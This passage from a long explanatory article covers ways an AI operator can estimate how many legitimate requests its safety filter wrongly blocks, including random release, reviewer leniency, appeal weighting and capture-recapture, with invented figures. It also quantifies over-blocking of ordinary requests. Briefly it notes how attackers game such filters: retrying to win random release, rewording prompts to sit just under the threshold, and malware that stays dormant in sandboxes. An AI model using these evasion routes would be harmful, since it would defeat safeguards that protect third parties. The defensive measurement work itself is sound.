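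The operator can make the estimate more precise by multiplying the total number of blocked requests, 1,500, by the legitimate share of the released ones, 68 out of 150. The result is still 680, but the standard error falls to about 58 because the calculation adjusts for how many requests happened to be released. Without that adjustment, releasing 165 requests by chance instead of 150 would tend to make the estimate 10% higher, even though the number of legitimate requests blocked was the same.

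A lower release probability lets fewer violating requests through but widens the interval. The table uses the true figures of 700 false and 800 correct blocks.

| Release probability | Requests released | Violating requests released | Standard error, weights alone | Standard error, using the known total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15 | 8 | 263 | 192 |
| 5% | 75 | 40 | 115 | 84 |
| 10% | 150 | 80 | 79 | 58 |
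| 20% | 300 | 160 | 53 | 39 |
| 50% | 750 | 400 | 26 | 19 |

If the operator releases 1% of blocked requests, the estimate is barely usable after one month. The operator would need ten months to release about as many requests as it would in one month at 10%.

### Stripe's fraud filter

Stripe, which processes card payments for online businesses, blocks payments that look fraudulent and so never learns whether the cardholder would have disputed them. Manapat explained the company's solution in *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a talk published in 2018. In the first version, Stripe released 5% of the payments that its filter would otherwise have blocked. In Manapat's illustration, which uses made-up numbers, the filter flags 100,000 of a million payments and Stripe releases 5,000 of them, of which 1,000 are legitimate. Because Stripe releases one in 20 flagged payments,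 each legitimate one represents 20, so the filter wrongly flags about 20,000 payments. That is 20% of the payments it flags and 2.2% of all legitimate payments.

Stripe then made payments with higher fraud scores less likely to be released. A payment just over the threshold could easily be legitimate, but Stripe would lose money and learn little by releasing one with the maximum score, which is almost certainly fraud. Manapat imagines a risk team that deliberately allows $10,000 of fraud a month and wants most of it to come from payments near the threshold.

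The same idea works for the AI operator. Suppose its 1,500 blocks fall into three bands:

| Filter's score | Legitimate | Violating | Release probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just over the threshold | 450 | 150 | 16% |
| Middle | 200 | 300 | 8% |
| Top | 50 | 350 | 3% |

With weights alone, this plan has a standard error of 79, the same as releasing 10% of everything, but it lets through about 59 violating requests instead of 80. For any given number of violating releases, the standard error is lowest when each band's release probability is proportional to the square root of its ratio of legitimate to violating requests. The operator has to guess those ratios from earlier reviews.

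If the curve falls too steeply, a few heavily weighted requests can dominate the estimate, as in Pinterest's sampling. Cutting the top band's probability to 0.1% would let through about ten fewer violating requests, but it would triple the standard error to 234. Stripe had this problem with a chart of its filter's accuracy over the previous 90 days. The line jumped whenever a payment with a weight of around 10,000 entered or left the window.

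Manapat also warns that payments may not be independent, because a fraudster whose card is declined will try again. The solution is to release or block the whole payment session. For a chat filter, the equivalent unit is a conversation, or perhaps a user.

Unlike an ordinary A/B test, which compares two versions on separate groups of users, this method can evaluate any number of candidate filters from the same log. To see how a higher threshold would have performed, Stripe applies it to the logged payments and adds up the weights.

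Stripe's *How we built it* says that the company's fraud filter wrongly blocks 0.1% of legitimate payments and that roughly one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent. If both figures are right, about half of the blocked payments are legitimate even if the filter catches all the fraud, and more if it misses some.

### Loans that a lender would have refused

Lenders have the same problem with the applicants they refuse. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) used unusual data from Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain. Monedo had approved 1,967 applications at random, including some it would normally have refused. Of these loans, 66% went bad, compared with 39% of loans approved in the normal way. A loan counted as bad if the borrower was behind on payments for at least three months in a row.

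These figures allow a rough estimate of how many refusals were mistakes. Monedo usually accepted 20% to 40% of applicants. If 39% of accepted applicants and 66% of all applicants would have defaulted, then between 16% and 27% of refused applicants would have repaid. This range is the lending equivalent of the false share of blocks.

The random loans also let Kozodoi and colleagues check how well accepted loans alone predict a credit model's AUROC for all applicants, which they couldn't otherwise have done. The predictions were typically off by 0.12, and giving extra weight to accepted loans that resembled the whole pool of applicants didn't help. A method that also used the refused applications, with a guess at each one's chance of default, reduced the error to 0.01.

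This knowledge was expensive because about 1,300 of the 1,967 loans went bad, compared with about 770 had they defaulted at the normal rate. *Adaptive bounded exploration and intermediate actions for data debiasing* (Yang, Liu and Naghizadeh, 2025) proposes limiting both how often a lender makes such exceptions and how far below its usual standard it goes. The paper also suggests testing doubtful applicants with a micro-loan, which costs less if it goes bad but is a weaker test, since someone who repays a small loan might still default on a large one.

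If the AI operator limits which requests it will release, those beyond the limit have no chance of getting through, and weighting can't be used to estimate how many of them were wrongly blocked. If it released requests only from the two lower bands, for example, it could estimate the 650 false blocks there, but the top band could contain anywhere from 0 to 400 more. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) notes that filling such a gap from observed cases typically requires strong assumptions about how outcomes change with the recorded features.

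When releasing blocked requests is possible but risky, choosing them carefully can help. *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) tested this approach on loans with known outcomes, hiding some of them and then trying to limit how large a prediction model's worst errors could be. Revealing about 16% of the hidden outcomes, chosen for how much uncertainty each would remove, eliminated a median of 61% of the uncertainty. Revealing the same share at random eliminated 16%. The method requires the analyst to state in advance how much the hidden cases could differ from similar visible ones, an assumption that random release with known probabilities doesn't need.

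### Why a released request still needs a verdict

AI operators rarely learn outcomes as clearly as card issuers and lenders do. A cardholder who sees an unfamiliar charge can dispute it, usually within two months, and a borrower who can't repay falls behind. But someone who obtains working malware from a chatbot has no reason to tell the operator. If the malware later turns up in a company's network, investigators may never trace it to the conversation.

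A lack of visible harm is therefore poor evidence that a request was legitimate. If the operator heard of harm from only one of the 150 released requests and counted the other 149 as legitimate, it would estimate 1,490 false blocks. Reviewers still have to judge the released requests, and their mistakes carry over into the estimate. With the error rates assumed earlier, they would judge about 75 of the 150 legitimate on average, which would make the estimate about 745.

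Reviewing a sample of blocked requests is usually a better way to judge them against the policy than letting some through. Reviewing 300 blocks gave a margin of error of 76. Releasing 150 blocked requests gives a margin of about 113, even when the estimate uses the known total, and lets about 80 violating requests through.

Release is more useful when the operator needs to know what happens afterwards. A user who asked about a toxin may go on to ask about treating patients or about contaminating food. An agent's command to delete files may turn out to affect only temporary ones. Random release also shows how blocking affects users, which reviewers can't learn from the text of the requests. If 3% of the people whose requests went through cancel their subscriptions, compared with 8% of those whose requests stayed blocked, the best estimate is that blocking raised the cancellation rate by five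 percentage points.

### Which requests an operator can release

Random release is easiest to defend when letting a violation through does little harm, as with a filter that blocks crude jokes or one that mistakes résumés for attempts to collect personal data. False blocks also do some harm, and the operator can't fix errors it doesn't know about. The filter in the example already misses 200 violations a month, and releasing 10% of blocked requests would raise that to about 280. For a mild category, the operator could reasonably accept that increase for a month or two.

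The same arithmetic is a reason not to release requests blocked by rules on biological weapons. Anthropic justified its broad biology filter by saying that misuse "could potentially be catastrophic". In the example, a rule on biological weapons accounts for 30 of the month's blocks, so a 10% release would let about three through. Even if all three were legitimate, the true share of legitimate requests among the rule's blocks could be as low as about 40%. The operator would risk a catastrophe to learn very little, and raising the release probability would increase that risk. It should set the probability to zero for such rules and say that the estimate excludes them.

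Who bears the risk also matters. A lender that makes a bad loan loses its own money. In payments, the company that screens a charge may not bear the loss, since the business that made the sale normally pays for a disputed charge. When an AI operator lets a request for malware through, the likely victims are strangers who never agreed to take part. In *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, a study of Facebook, Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022) similarly object that exempting some users from moderation would leave content online that may harm others, and that malicious users could exploit the randomness.

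Attackers can easily exploit random release by resending a blocked request. If each attempt has a separate 10% chance of release, ten attempts give a 65% chance of getting the request through. The operator should therefore make the random draw once for each user and apply the result to all their retries, though an attacker with many accounts can still get around this. Charging for attempts also helps. Anthropic charges for some requests that it blocks before the model has written anything, to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. It does this only for biology, frontier AI development and distillation (using a model's answers to train another), the categories in which it says its false positive rates are lowest.

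### Releasing to a reviewer, a weaker model or a sandbox

An operator can get part of the information without giving the user the full result, for example by letting the model answer the blocked request and showing the answer only to a reviewer. The reviewer can then see whether the model would have refused anyway and whether the answer contained anything dangerous, but not what the user would have done next. The operator can do this for every blocked request, which eliminates sampling error, but on the most dangerous subjects the operator would be producing and storing the text the filter exists to prevent.

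Another option is to send the request to a weaker model, as Anthropic already does with most blocked messages. OpenAI lets some users whose requests trigger extra safety checks retry with a faster, less capable model. In both cases the conversation can continue, and the follow-up questions may show what the user wanted. Like a micro-loan, this test risks less but also reveals less. An attacker may give up when the answers are poor, or behave well after seeing a notice about the switch. A legitimate user may also leave, so a short conversation is weak evidence of bad intent.

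For agents, the operator can run a blocked action in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the environment with no access to real files or the internet. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex*, a safety document for its coding model, says the company's coding agents are meant to run in isolated environments anyway. A sandbox can show that a suspicious script only reformats a spreadsheet. It is less useful for an action whose effect depends on the outside world, such as an email or a bank transfer. Malicious code can also check whether it is in a sandbox and stay harmless until it gets out. OpenAI advises developers of security agents to also review each proposed action, pause ambiguous ones for human approval and block actions when no review is available.

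### Comparisons around a threshold

Operators sometimes start allowing requests they used to block without choosing them at random, as Anthropic did when it narrowed its biology filter in August 2026. The operator can then see what the newly allowed requests are like, but to estimate from them how many earlier blocks were wrong, it has to assume that people send the same requests as before. That is doubtful after a public announcement, which may bring back biologists who had given up and attract people who want to test the new limits. The change also gives the operator no information about the requests that remain blocked. If the invented operator raised its threshold and allowed the 600 requests in its lowest band, it could learn that about 450 were legitimate. Applying that 75% to all 1,500 blocks would give 1,125 false blocks instead of 700.

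Even without changing anything, an operator can compare requests just above the threshold with those just below it. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues did this with 412 million Facebook comments from the summer of 2022. They compared comments that scored within five percentage points of a threshold for hiding or deletion, assuming that those on either side were otherwise alike. Users whose comments Facebook deleted broke the rules less often afterwards.

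The threshold didn't settle every case. Facebook could remove a comment with a lower score after a user reported it, or spare one with a higher score for other reasons. Statisticians handle this with a fuzzy regression discontinuity design:

effect of a block = jump in the outcome at the threshold / jump in the share blocked.

Suppose 4% of users whose requests score just below an AI filter's threshold cancel their subscriptions, compared with 7% of those just above it, and the share blocked jumps from 10% to 85%. Dividing the 3-point difference in cancellations by the 0.75 difference in the share blocked gives an estimated effect of four percentage points per block. This estimate applies only near the threshold, and it assumes that nothing else changes there and that users can't control which side they land on. Attackers who reword a request until it just gets through would break the second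 assumption, because they would fill the band below the threshold with violations.

Language models also create some randomness, since the same model may refuse a prompt once and answer it the next time. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used this to measure how refusals affect whether users send another message, by comparing conversations that began with nearly identical prompts. The study had enough data for 13 combinations of one model and one set of conversations. In seven of them, a refusal reduced the share of users who continued by 3 to 17 percentage points. In the other six, the effect was indistinguishable from zero.

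The method assumes that, among prompts matched on content and apparent risk, nothing else affects both whether the model refuses and whether the user continues. It also requires that the model could have either refused or answered each prompt. The results measure how a refusal affects the user's decision to continue, not whether the refusal was correct. The method is less useful for a separate input filter, which may always give the same result for the same text.

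### Reviewers of differing strictness

When reviewers decide whether to release blocked requests, some will be more lenient than others. If the operator assigns requests to reviewers at random, it can use these differences in leniency much as researchers have used differences between judges. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (Chen, Li and Mao, 2023) examines what can be learned from such differences.

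Suppose a lenient reviewer releases 60% of the requests assigned to them and a strict one releases 40%. Later evidence shows that 50% of all the requests assigned to the lenient reviewer were both released and legitimate, compared with 36% for the strict one. The difference in legitimate releases divided by the difference in releases is

(50% − 36%) / (60% − 40%) = 70%.

If the lenient reviewer would release everything the strict one would, then 70% of the requests on which they differ are legitimate. To apply that figure to all the requests, the operator needs a much stronger assumption. The choice of reviewer may matter more for some requests than for others because of facts the operator can't see, and those facts must be unrelated to whether the requests are legitimate. The assumption would fail if, for example, the lenient reviewer mostly gave the benefit of the doubt to people whose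 requests turned out to be legitimate. Chen and colleagues consider the conditions for an exact answer too strong for many settings, so they also derive ranges.

In the example, the lenient reviewer's cases show that at least 50% of requests are legitimate. The 40% that remain blocked could all be legitimate too, so the share could be as high as 90%. The strict reviewer's cases give a range of 36% to 96%, which doesn't narrow this. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, a 2026 paper, also obtains only ranges when the decision-maker may have seen facts missing from the records.

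### Verified professionals

AI companies also deliberately let some users past their filters. The *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) gives approved security professionals versions of Anthropic's models with fewer blocks. Organisations can apply for any of three levels of access, but individuals can apply only for the lowest. Running the standard filter on these users' requests without enforcing its decisions would show which requests it would have blocked and what happened when they went through.

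Suppose the standard filter would have blocked 200 of these requests and reviewers judge 196 of them legitimate, or 98%. This is good evidence about verified users, but it applies to everyone else only if unverified people who send similar requests are just as likely to have a legitimate purpose. The programme exists because Anthropic doubts that. Anthropic checks who applicants are, what work they do and how they secure their systems. Approved users also generally have to let Anthropic retain their data to monitor for misuse, which discourages abuse.

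The sensitivity formula in Mansouri's paper shows how much this matters. If *p* is the legitimate share among verified users, and the odds of legitimacy among other users could be up to Γ times lower, the share among those others could be as low as

*p* / [ *p* + Γ(1 − *p*) ].

With *p* at 98% and Γ at 50, the lower limit is 49%. A factor this large could be realistic for requests to write exploits if the verification process works well.

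OpenAI has a similar programme called Daybreak, which lets approved users of its Codex app switch on reduced refusals request by request. Comparing requests with the switch on and off wouldn't isolate the filter's effect, because people will use the switch mainly when they expect a block. An operator that can't admit all its approved applicants at once could instead choose their start dates at random. For a few weeks, it could fairly compare the applicants still waiting with those already admitted, without giving anyone access it hadn't already approved.

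## Combining the sources into one estimate

The invented operator now has three estimates of the month's false blocks: 706 from corrected review, 680 from random release, and 1,000 from extrapolating the overturn rate on appeals. Whether an estimate belongs in the combined figure depends on its assumptions about the blocks nobody has judged, so it helps to start with no assumptions about them.

### What holds without assumptions

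Suppose the operator's only evidence is the month's 60 appeals, and it decided them all correctly. It found 40 false blocks and 20 correct ones. Anywhere from none to all of the other 1,440 blocks could be false, so the total number of false blocks is between 40 and 1,480.

The economist Charles Manski introduced bounds of this kind in 1989. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (Molinari, 2020) retells the original example, which asks how likely a homeless person is to have a home six months later when researchers can find only some of the people they first interviewed. If they find 60% of them and half of those have homes (invented figures), the probability is between 30% and 70%. The width of the range equals the share of people they couldn't find, so interviewing more people wouldn't narrow it if the same share went missing.

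Assumptions do narrow it. The rows on appeals below use the formula for the overturn rate and take the operator's decisions as correct.

| Evidence | Assumption | False blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 60 appeals | None about the other blocks | 40 to 1,480 |
| 60 appeals | Wrongly blocked users are at least as likely to appeal as rightly blocked ones | 40 to 1,000 |
| 60 appeals | They are also at most ten times as likely | 250 to 1,000 |
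| 60 appeals | Both are equally likely to appeal | 1,000 |
| 300 reviews | The sample is random, and the calibration set shows how often reviewers err | 595 to 817 |

Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, calls the trade-off the "Law of Decreasing Credibility", meaning that stronger assumptions make a conclusion less believable. The single figure of 1,000 therefore deserves the least trust, even though it looks the most precise.

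Random sampling largely avoids this trade-off. To extend the reviewers' verdicts to the other 1,200 blocks, the operator has to assume that the unread blocks resemble the read ones, an assumption statisticians call "missing at random". Manski thinks this assumption is rarely credible when nobody controlled which data went missing, but he accepts it for an ideal randomized experiment. A random sample of blocks comes close to that ideal, unless reviewers skip the difficult ones.

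When several ranges all contain the true number, that number must lie where they overlap. In Manski's example, data from three doctors put their patients' chance of survival at 0.4 to 0.7, 0.2 to 0.6 and 0.5 to 1. If the chance is the same for all three, it must be between 0.5 and 0.6, and the narrowest range, 0.4 to 0.7, doesn't narrow the estimate further. If no value fell within all three ranges, at least one assumption would be wrong.

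### Averaging review and random release

Review and random release both use random samples, so the operator can average their estimates. The most precise average weights each estimate by one divided by the square of its standard error.

The simplest standard error for the corrected review is 1,500 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) / (*a* − *b*), or about 51. The one for random release is about 78. The combined figures are

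estimate = (706/51² + 680/78²) / (1/51² + 1/78²) ≈ 698

standard error = 1 / √(1/51² + 1/78²) ≈ 43.

Review gets 70% of the weight because it is more precise. Its standard error of 51 is slightly too low because it treats the reviewers' error rates as exactly known. The margin of 111 blocks calculated earlier includes uncertainty in those rates and corresponds to a standard error of 57. With that value, the combined estimate is 697, with a standard error of 46 and a 95% interval of about 607 to 787.

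The operator should average the two estimates only if they agree reasonably well. Here they differ by 26, and the standard error of the difference is about 93, so chance easily explains the gap. If they differed by 300, the operator should look for the cause, because averaging a sound estimate with a flawed one could give a worse result than using the sound one alone.

The errors in the two estimates also have to be independent. The figure of 680 depends on the verdicts on the released requests being correct. If the same reviewers judged both samples and shared a misunderstanding of the policy, averaging the estimates wouldn't remove the resulting bias. Even without a shared bias, a correlation of 0.3 between the two errors would raise the combined standard error from 43 to 48.

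Finally, both estimates must cover the same blocks. If 30 of an operator's 1,500 blocks fall under its biological weapons rule, and it never releases requests blocked under that rule, it should average the two estimates for the other 1,470 blocks, then add the review estimate for the 30.

### Why the appeal figure stays out

The appeal figure of 1,000 comes from 60 appeals, which gives it an apparent standard error of about 91. Including it in the same formula would move the combined estimate from 698 to about 750, further from the true 700, but shrink the standard error from 43 to 39, so the operator would be more confident in a worse estimate. The formula accounts only for chance, whereas the appeal figure is wrong mainly because of who appeals, and more appeals wouldn't fix that.

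Appeals still provide two checks. First, they set a minimum number of false blocks for each rule. If review suggests that a rule made five false blocks but the operator has already reversed 12 on good evidence, the review's estimate is too low. Second, they help show how much more likely wrongly blocked users are to appeal than rightly blocked ones. If there were 698 false blocks, they were about 2.3 times as likely. If that ratio rose to eight the next month with no change to the appeal procedure, the operator should suspect an error in one of its other estimates.

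### Modelling who appeals or overrides

An operator with no random sample can try to correct for who appeals. It estimates how likely each kind of blocked user is to appeal, then applies inverse-probability weighting, as with random release. Suppose paying customers appeal more often than free users:

| | Blocks | Appeals | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paying customers | 300 | 40 | 32 |
| Free users | 1,200 | 20 | 8 |

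Each appeal from a paying customer represents 7.5 false blocks, and each appeal from a free user represents 60. With 32 appeals from paying customers and 8 from free users, the total is 32 × 7.5 + 8 × 60 = 720 false blocks, a much better estimate than 1,000.

The method works only if, within each group, wrongly blocked users are no more likely to appeal than rightly blocked ones. The appeals alone can't show whether this is true. If wrongly blocked free users were twice as likely to appeal as rightly blocked ones, the same table would imply 540 false blocks. Every group also needs some chance of being included, as with random release.

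Overrides can be reweighted in the same way, but the condition this requires is even less likely to hold for a chat filter, because an attacker may dismiss every warning.

A selection model, of the kind James Heckman introduced in 1979, can be used even when wrongly blocked users are more or less likely to appeal than other blocked users. It models the decision to appeal together with whether the block was wrong. In practice, this requires something that affects whether people appeal but is unrelated to whether the block was wrong, such as a one-click appeal button shown to a random half of blocked users. The model also assumes a particular statistical link between appealing and being wrongly blocked, which is hard to check, so reviewing a random sample of a few hundred blocks is usually a better use of the operator's time.

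### Adding a predictive model

A doubly robust estimate combines a model's guess for every block with verdicts on some of them. Let *g*ᵢ be the model's estimate of the probability that block *i* is false. With *R*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ and *p*ᵢ as in the formula for random release,

estimated false blocks = Σ *g*ᵢ + Σ *R*ᵢ(*y*ᵢ − *g*ᵢ) / *p*ᵢ.

The first sum is the model's prediction for all 1,500 blocks. The second uses the released requests to correct the model's errors. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) uses the same construction to combine language models' predictions with human labels. The earlier example used prediction-powered inference to combine a model's verdicts with experts' verdicts. Zou, Witten and Williamson (2026) show in *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* that this method belongs to the same family.

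For the plan that releases 16%, 8% and 3% of requests in three score bands, weights alone gave a standard error of 79. A crude model might guess a false share of 70% for the lowest band, 50% for the middle and 20% for the top. By itself, it would predict 750 false blocks, 50 too many. The second sum removes that error on average, and the combined estimate has a standard error of about 59. If the model instead had the bands backwards, guessing 20%, 50% and 80%, the combined estimate would still be right on average, but its standard error would be about 101.

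The name "doubly robust" comes from cases where the operator doesn't know the selection probabilities and has to estimate them, as with appeals. *Doubly Robust Inference when Combining Probability and Non-probability Samples with High-dimensional Data* (2019) defines a doubly robust estimate as one that is unbiased if either the outcome model or the selection model is right. If both are wrong, the estimate can be biased. An operator that sets the release probabilities itself already has the selection model right. *Double Robust Semi-Supervised Inference for the Mean* (2021) finds that the plain average of the labelled cases, which lacks this protection, doesn't converge to the true value when selection is biased, even with many labels.

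### Estimating from the overlap of two sources

Capture–recapture was developed for counting animals. Biologists catch and mark some fish, release them, and later see how many of a second catch carry marks. If the two catches are independent,

total = (size of first catch × size of second catch) / number in both.

An operator could estimate the total number of false blocks by comparing two lists of confirmed ones. Suppose there are actually 700 false blocks, of which appeals confirm 40 and reviewers who follow up on thumbs-down ratings confirm 100. If 16 blocks are on both lists, the estimate is 40 × 100 / 16 = 250, far below the true number.

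The estimate is so low because some mistakes are conspicuous. Say that 100 of the false blocks are absurd, like a ban over a chessboard, and the other 600 are merely annoying:

| | True number | Appeals | Ratings | Both | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absurd | 100 | 25 | 60 | 15 | 100 |
| Annoying | 600 | 15 | 40 | 1 | 600 |
| Together | 700 | 40 | 100 | 16 | 250 |

Absurd blocks tend to appear on both lists, which makes the overlap large and the estimated total small. Estimating each kind separately gives the right answer here, but the estimate of 600 depends on a single shared case and would be 300 if there were two.

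Lists that tend to include different people cause the opposite error, an overestimate. Das, Kennedy and Jewell (2021), in *Doubly robust capture-recapture methods for estimating population size*, imagine two equally populous regions. People in one have a 90% chance of being on the first list and a 10% chance of being on the second, and in the other region the chances are reversed. With 1,000 people in each region, the lists would have 1,000 names each and share 180, giving an estimate of about 5,600 people instead of 2,000. Something similar could happen if appeals came mostly from English speakers and ratings mostly from everyone else. Das and colleagues assume the lists are independent only among people with the same recorded characteristics, which helps if the operator has recorded the characteristics that affect who appears on each list.

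*Estimating the number of injection drug users in greater Victoria, Canada* points out that you can't tell whether two lists are independent from those lists alone. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends at least three sources for this reason. But an operator can guarantee independence by making one of the lists a random sample. *A Design and Analytic Strategy for Monitoring Disease Positivity and Case Characteristics* (Lyles, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proposes this for places such as retirement homes, where voluntary testing mostly attracts people with symptoms. Staff would test a random sample after voluntary testing closes, so that being selected can't affect who volunteers.

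Doerfler, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting*, extend the method to a voluntary source that records only positive results, much like a list of successful appeals. The operator counts the 40 confirmed false blocks once and uses the random sample only for the other 1,460. Suppose the sample contains 292 of those, and 132 of the 292 are false. The estimate is

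40 + 1,460 × 132/292 = 700.

This makes no assumption about who appeals, but it requires the verdicts to be correct. *Utilizing a Capture-Recapture Strategy to Accelerate Infectious Disease Surveillance* (2023) adapts the design to tests that sometimes give wrong results. The gain is tiny here, since 40 appeals reduce the standard error only from 38.7 to 38.1. If appeals had confirmed 400 of the 700 false blocks, the standard error would fall to about 30.

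### Whether a change is real

Suppose the operator estimates 700 false blocks in May, with a standard error of 46, and 900 in June, with a standard error of 50. Both months had a million requests, so the counts are comparable. The estimated increase is 200, with a standard error of √(46² + 50²), or about 68. The 95% interval runs from 67 to 333, so the increase is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

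The operator could easily miss a smaller change. With a standard error of 46 in both months, it would have an 80% chance of detecting a change of about 180 false blocks, a quarter of May's total. Dobi and colleagues report that Pinterest can detect weekly changes of 5% to 6.5%, but it labels 10,000 to 100,000 items a day for each policy area. When an alert fires, Pinterest's system labels the same sample again before anyone accepts the change as genuine.

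Even a genuine change may not mean the filter got worse. Suppose between May and June the operator relaxed its policy, updated the filter and gained new customers. The effect of the policy change is the easiest to separate. Reviewers judge June's sample again under May's policy and find 850 false blocks instead of 900. The other 50 are requests that only the new policy permits, but the filter still blocks.

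To separate the filter from the traffic, the operator runs each filter version on both months' stored requests, and reviewers judge a sample of what each version would have blocked, using May's policy throughout:

| | May's requests | June's requests |
|---|---|---|
| May's filter | 700 | 760 |
| June's filter | 750 | 850 |

Changing the filter first adds 50 false blocks, and then changing the traffic adds 100. In the other order, changing the traffic adds 60 and then changing the filter adds 90. The results differ because the new filter does particularly badly on the new customers' requests, and neither order is more correct. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) describes the same dependence on order. Averaging the two orders attributes 70 false blocks to the filter and 80 to the traffic, but publishing all four numbers is more informative.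 Each number has sampling error, so the split is less precise than the total.

### Groups that an average hides

Reviewers judged 45 of the month's 60 blocked Vietnamese requests legitimate. If users sent about 4,500 legitimate requests in Vietnamese that month (an invented figure), the false positive rate for that language was 1%, about 14 times the overall rate of 0.07%. Eliminating all 45 mistakes would lower the overall rate only to about 0.066%, so an operator that watched only the overall rate might never notice the problem or that it had been fixed.

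To compare groups, the operator needs each group's false positive rate, because the share of blocks that are wrong also depends on how many violating requests the group sends. Calculating this rate requires knowing how many legitimate requests each group sent. The operator can count requests by language fairly easily and by topic with a classifier, but it rarely knows users' professions and may have to ask a sample of users.

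If an operator compares 40 groups that all have the same true rate, about two will differ from the average by chance at the usual 5% level. The operator should therefore check any group that differs with a fresh sample, as it would a suspicious cluster. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) searches for groups where a model's performance has fallen. In its method, experts set in advance the smallest group and the smallest change worth finding.

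The groups that suffer most from wrongful blocks may also have the fewest verdicts, for example because they seldom appeal. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) warns that when past decisions determine which outcomes are visible, the labelled data may leave out the people whom unfairness harms most. The operator can still apply the no-assumption bounds to each group, but the range will be wide for a group with few verdicts.

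A decision is sometimes possible even when the ranges are wide. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* shows that, for certain measures of accuracy and fairness, data with missing outcomes can sometimes be enough to prove that a better rule exists. The paper then constructs a rule that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes were.

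### What a published figure should contain

A false positive rate is of little use to outsiders unless they know how the operator defined and measured it. The invented operator could publish the following for May:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Estimate and interval | About 700 false blocks, or 0.07% (95% interval 0.06% to 0.08%) |
| Unit | One request, not a conversation or a user |
| Denominator | All 1,000,000 requests, nearly all of them legitimate |
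| Definition of a block | Refusals, reroutes to a weaker model and requests held for review; deliberate blocks of harmless requests count and also appear separately |
| Policy and filter versions | The versions in force throughout May |
| Source of verdicts | Reviewers who didn't see the filter's decision, corrected using 200 requests with known verdicts; separate verdicts on 150 released requests |
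| Sampling frame | Every block in May, with the number of blocks whose text reviewers couldn't read |
| Breakdown by group | Rates and intervals by language, topic and rule, with small groups pooled over several months |

The interval covers sampling error and uncertainty in the reviewers' error rates. If reviewers couldn't read some blocks, the operator should also give the no-assumption range.

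Anthropic gives a unit and a sampling frame for auto mode's 0.4%, but doesn't say who or what judged the sampled items. Pinterest keeps the sampled items, their weights, the labels and the versions of the policy, prompt and model for every run, so its staff can audit any number later. But it doesn't publish absolute rates for sensitive policies, so outsiders can't check them. An AI operator might also withhold the rates for individual weapons rules to avoid helping attackers, but that would be a weak reason to withhold the rate for résumés.

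## What happens when rules are tuned on these signals

Operators collect evidence about false blocks mainly to reduce them, but changing the filter also changes the evidence they get next. A few of the filter's blocks produce labels, such as a successful appeal or a reviewer's verdict, and engineers use these labels to rewrite the rules or retrain the filter. The new filter blocks different requests, so the next batch of labels comes from different users and subjects. This feedback loop can make the measured error rate fall much faster than the real one.

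### Tuning on appeals

Suppose the invented operator's 700 false blocks are split evenly between medical and security questions. Medical users win 35 appeals and security users win 5, perhaps because security engineers find it quicker to reword a question or use another tool than to appeal. The operator sees that nearly nine in ten successful appeals concern medicine, so it relaxes the medical rule and leaves the security rule alone.

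| | False blocks before | False blocks after | Successful appeals before | Successful appeals after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 350 | 50 | 35 | 5 |
| Security | 350 | 350 | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 700 | 400 | 40 | 10 |

Successful appeals fall by 75%, but false blocks fall by only 43%. Relaxing the rule may still have been a good decision, since it removed 300 mistakes, but the operator will overestimate the improvement if it uses appeals to measure the result. Before the change, there were 17.5 false blocks for every successful appeal. If the operator assumes that this ratio still holds, it will estimate that 175 false blocks remain. The ratio has actually risen to 40, because most of the remaining mistakes affect people who seldom appeal.

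The appeals also mislead the operator about which rule to fix next. Each rule now produces five successful appeals, although the security rule wrongly blocks seven times as many requests. If the operator investigates only rules with at least ten successful appeals a month, it will never investigate the security rule. A random sample of 300 blocks from the first month would have contained about 70 false blocks of each kind.

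Appeals also don't show whether the relaxed rule lets too much through, because users appeal only when they are blocked. If the relaxed medical rule lets through 60 more violating requests, the filter's misses rise from 200 to 260, but the appeal figures don't change.

### How a loop runs away

Predictive policing software uses past crime records to decide where to send officers, who then add new records. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this with one officer, two districts and an urn of coloured balls. Each day the officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the district of that colour. If the officer finds a crime, another ball of that colour goes into the urn. The mix of colours represents the software's estimate of where crime happens, and it also sets the odds of where the officer goes next.

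If both districts have the same crime rate, the urn settles at a random mix, which generally isn't half and half. The odds of each mix depend only on the balls the urn started with. If the crime rates are 10% and 11%, the officer ends up spending nearly all their time in the second district. Balls for that district are added slightly faster, which brings more patrols, which find more crime. Ensign and colleagues also ran the model with estimates of drug use in Oakland, California. Patrolling two districts in proportion to crime would have sent 56.7% of patrols to the one with more crime, but in the simulation that share approached 100%.

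Crimes that residents report enter the records regardless of where the officer is, so they partly correct the error. When reported crimes count as much as those the officer discovers, the paper's formula gives the busier Oakland district about 60% of patrols, which is much closer to 56.7% but still too high.

A filter operator would create the same loop by assigning reviewers to rules in proportion to the mistakes they have found there. If 10% of the blocks under one rule are wrong and 11% under another, the reviewers will eventually spend nearly all their time on the second rule. Mistakes under the first rule would then go unnoticed, even if they became much more common.

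Ensign and colleagues' solution is to discard some of the discovered crimes. If the officer patrols one district on 90% of days, the software ignores 90% of the crimes found there and 10% of those found in the other district. On average, this has the same effect as inverse-probability weighting, and in the simulations the urn then approached the true crime rates. The solution assumes that officers and residents record crime at its true rate everywhere, and Ensign and colleagues warn that it may not work otherwise. An operator using it would similarly have to assume that reviewers are equally accurate under every rule.

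### When repeated retraining settles

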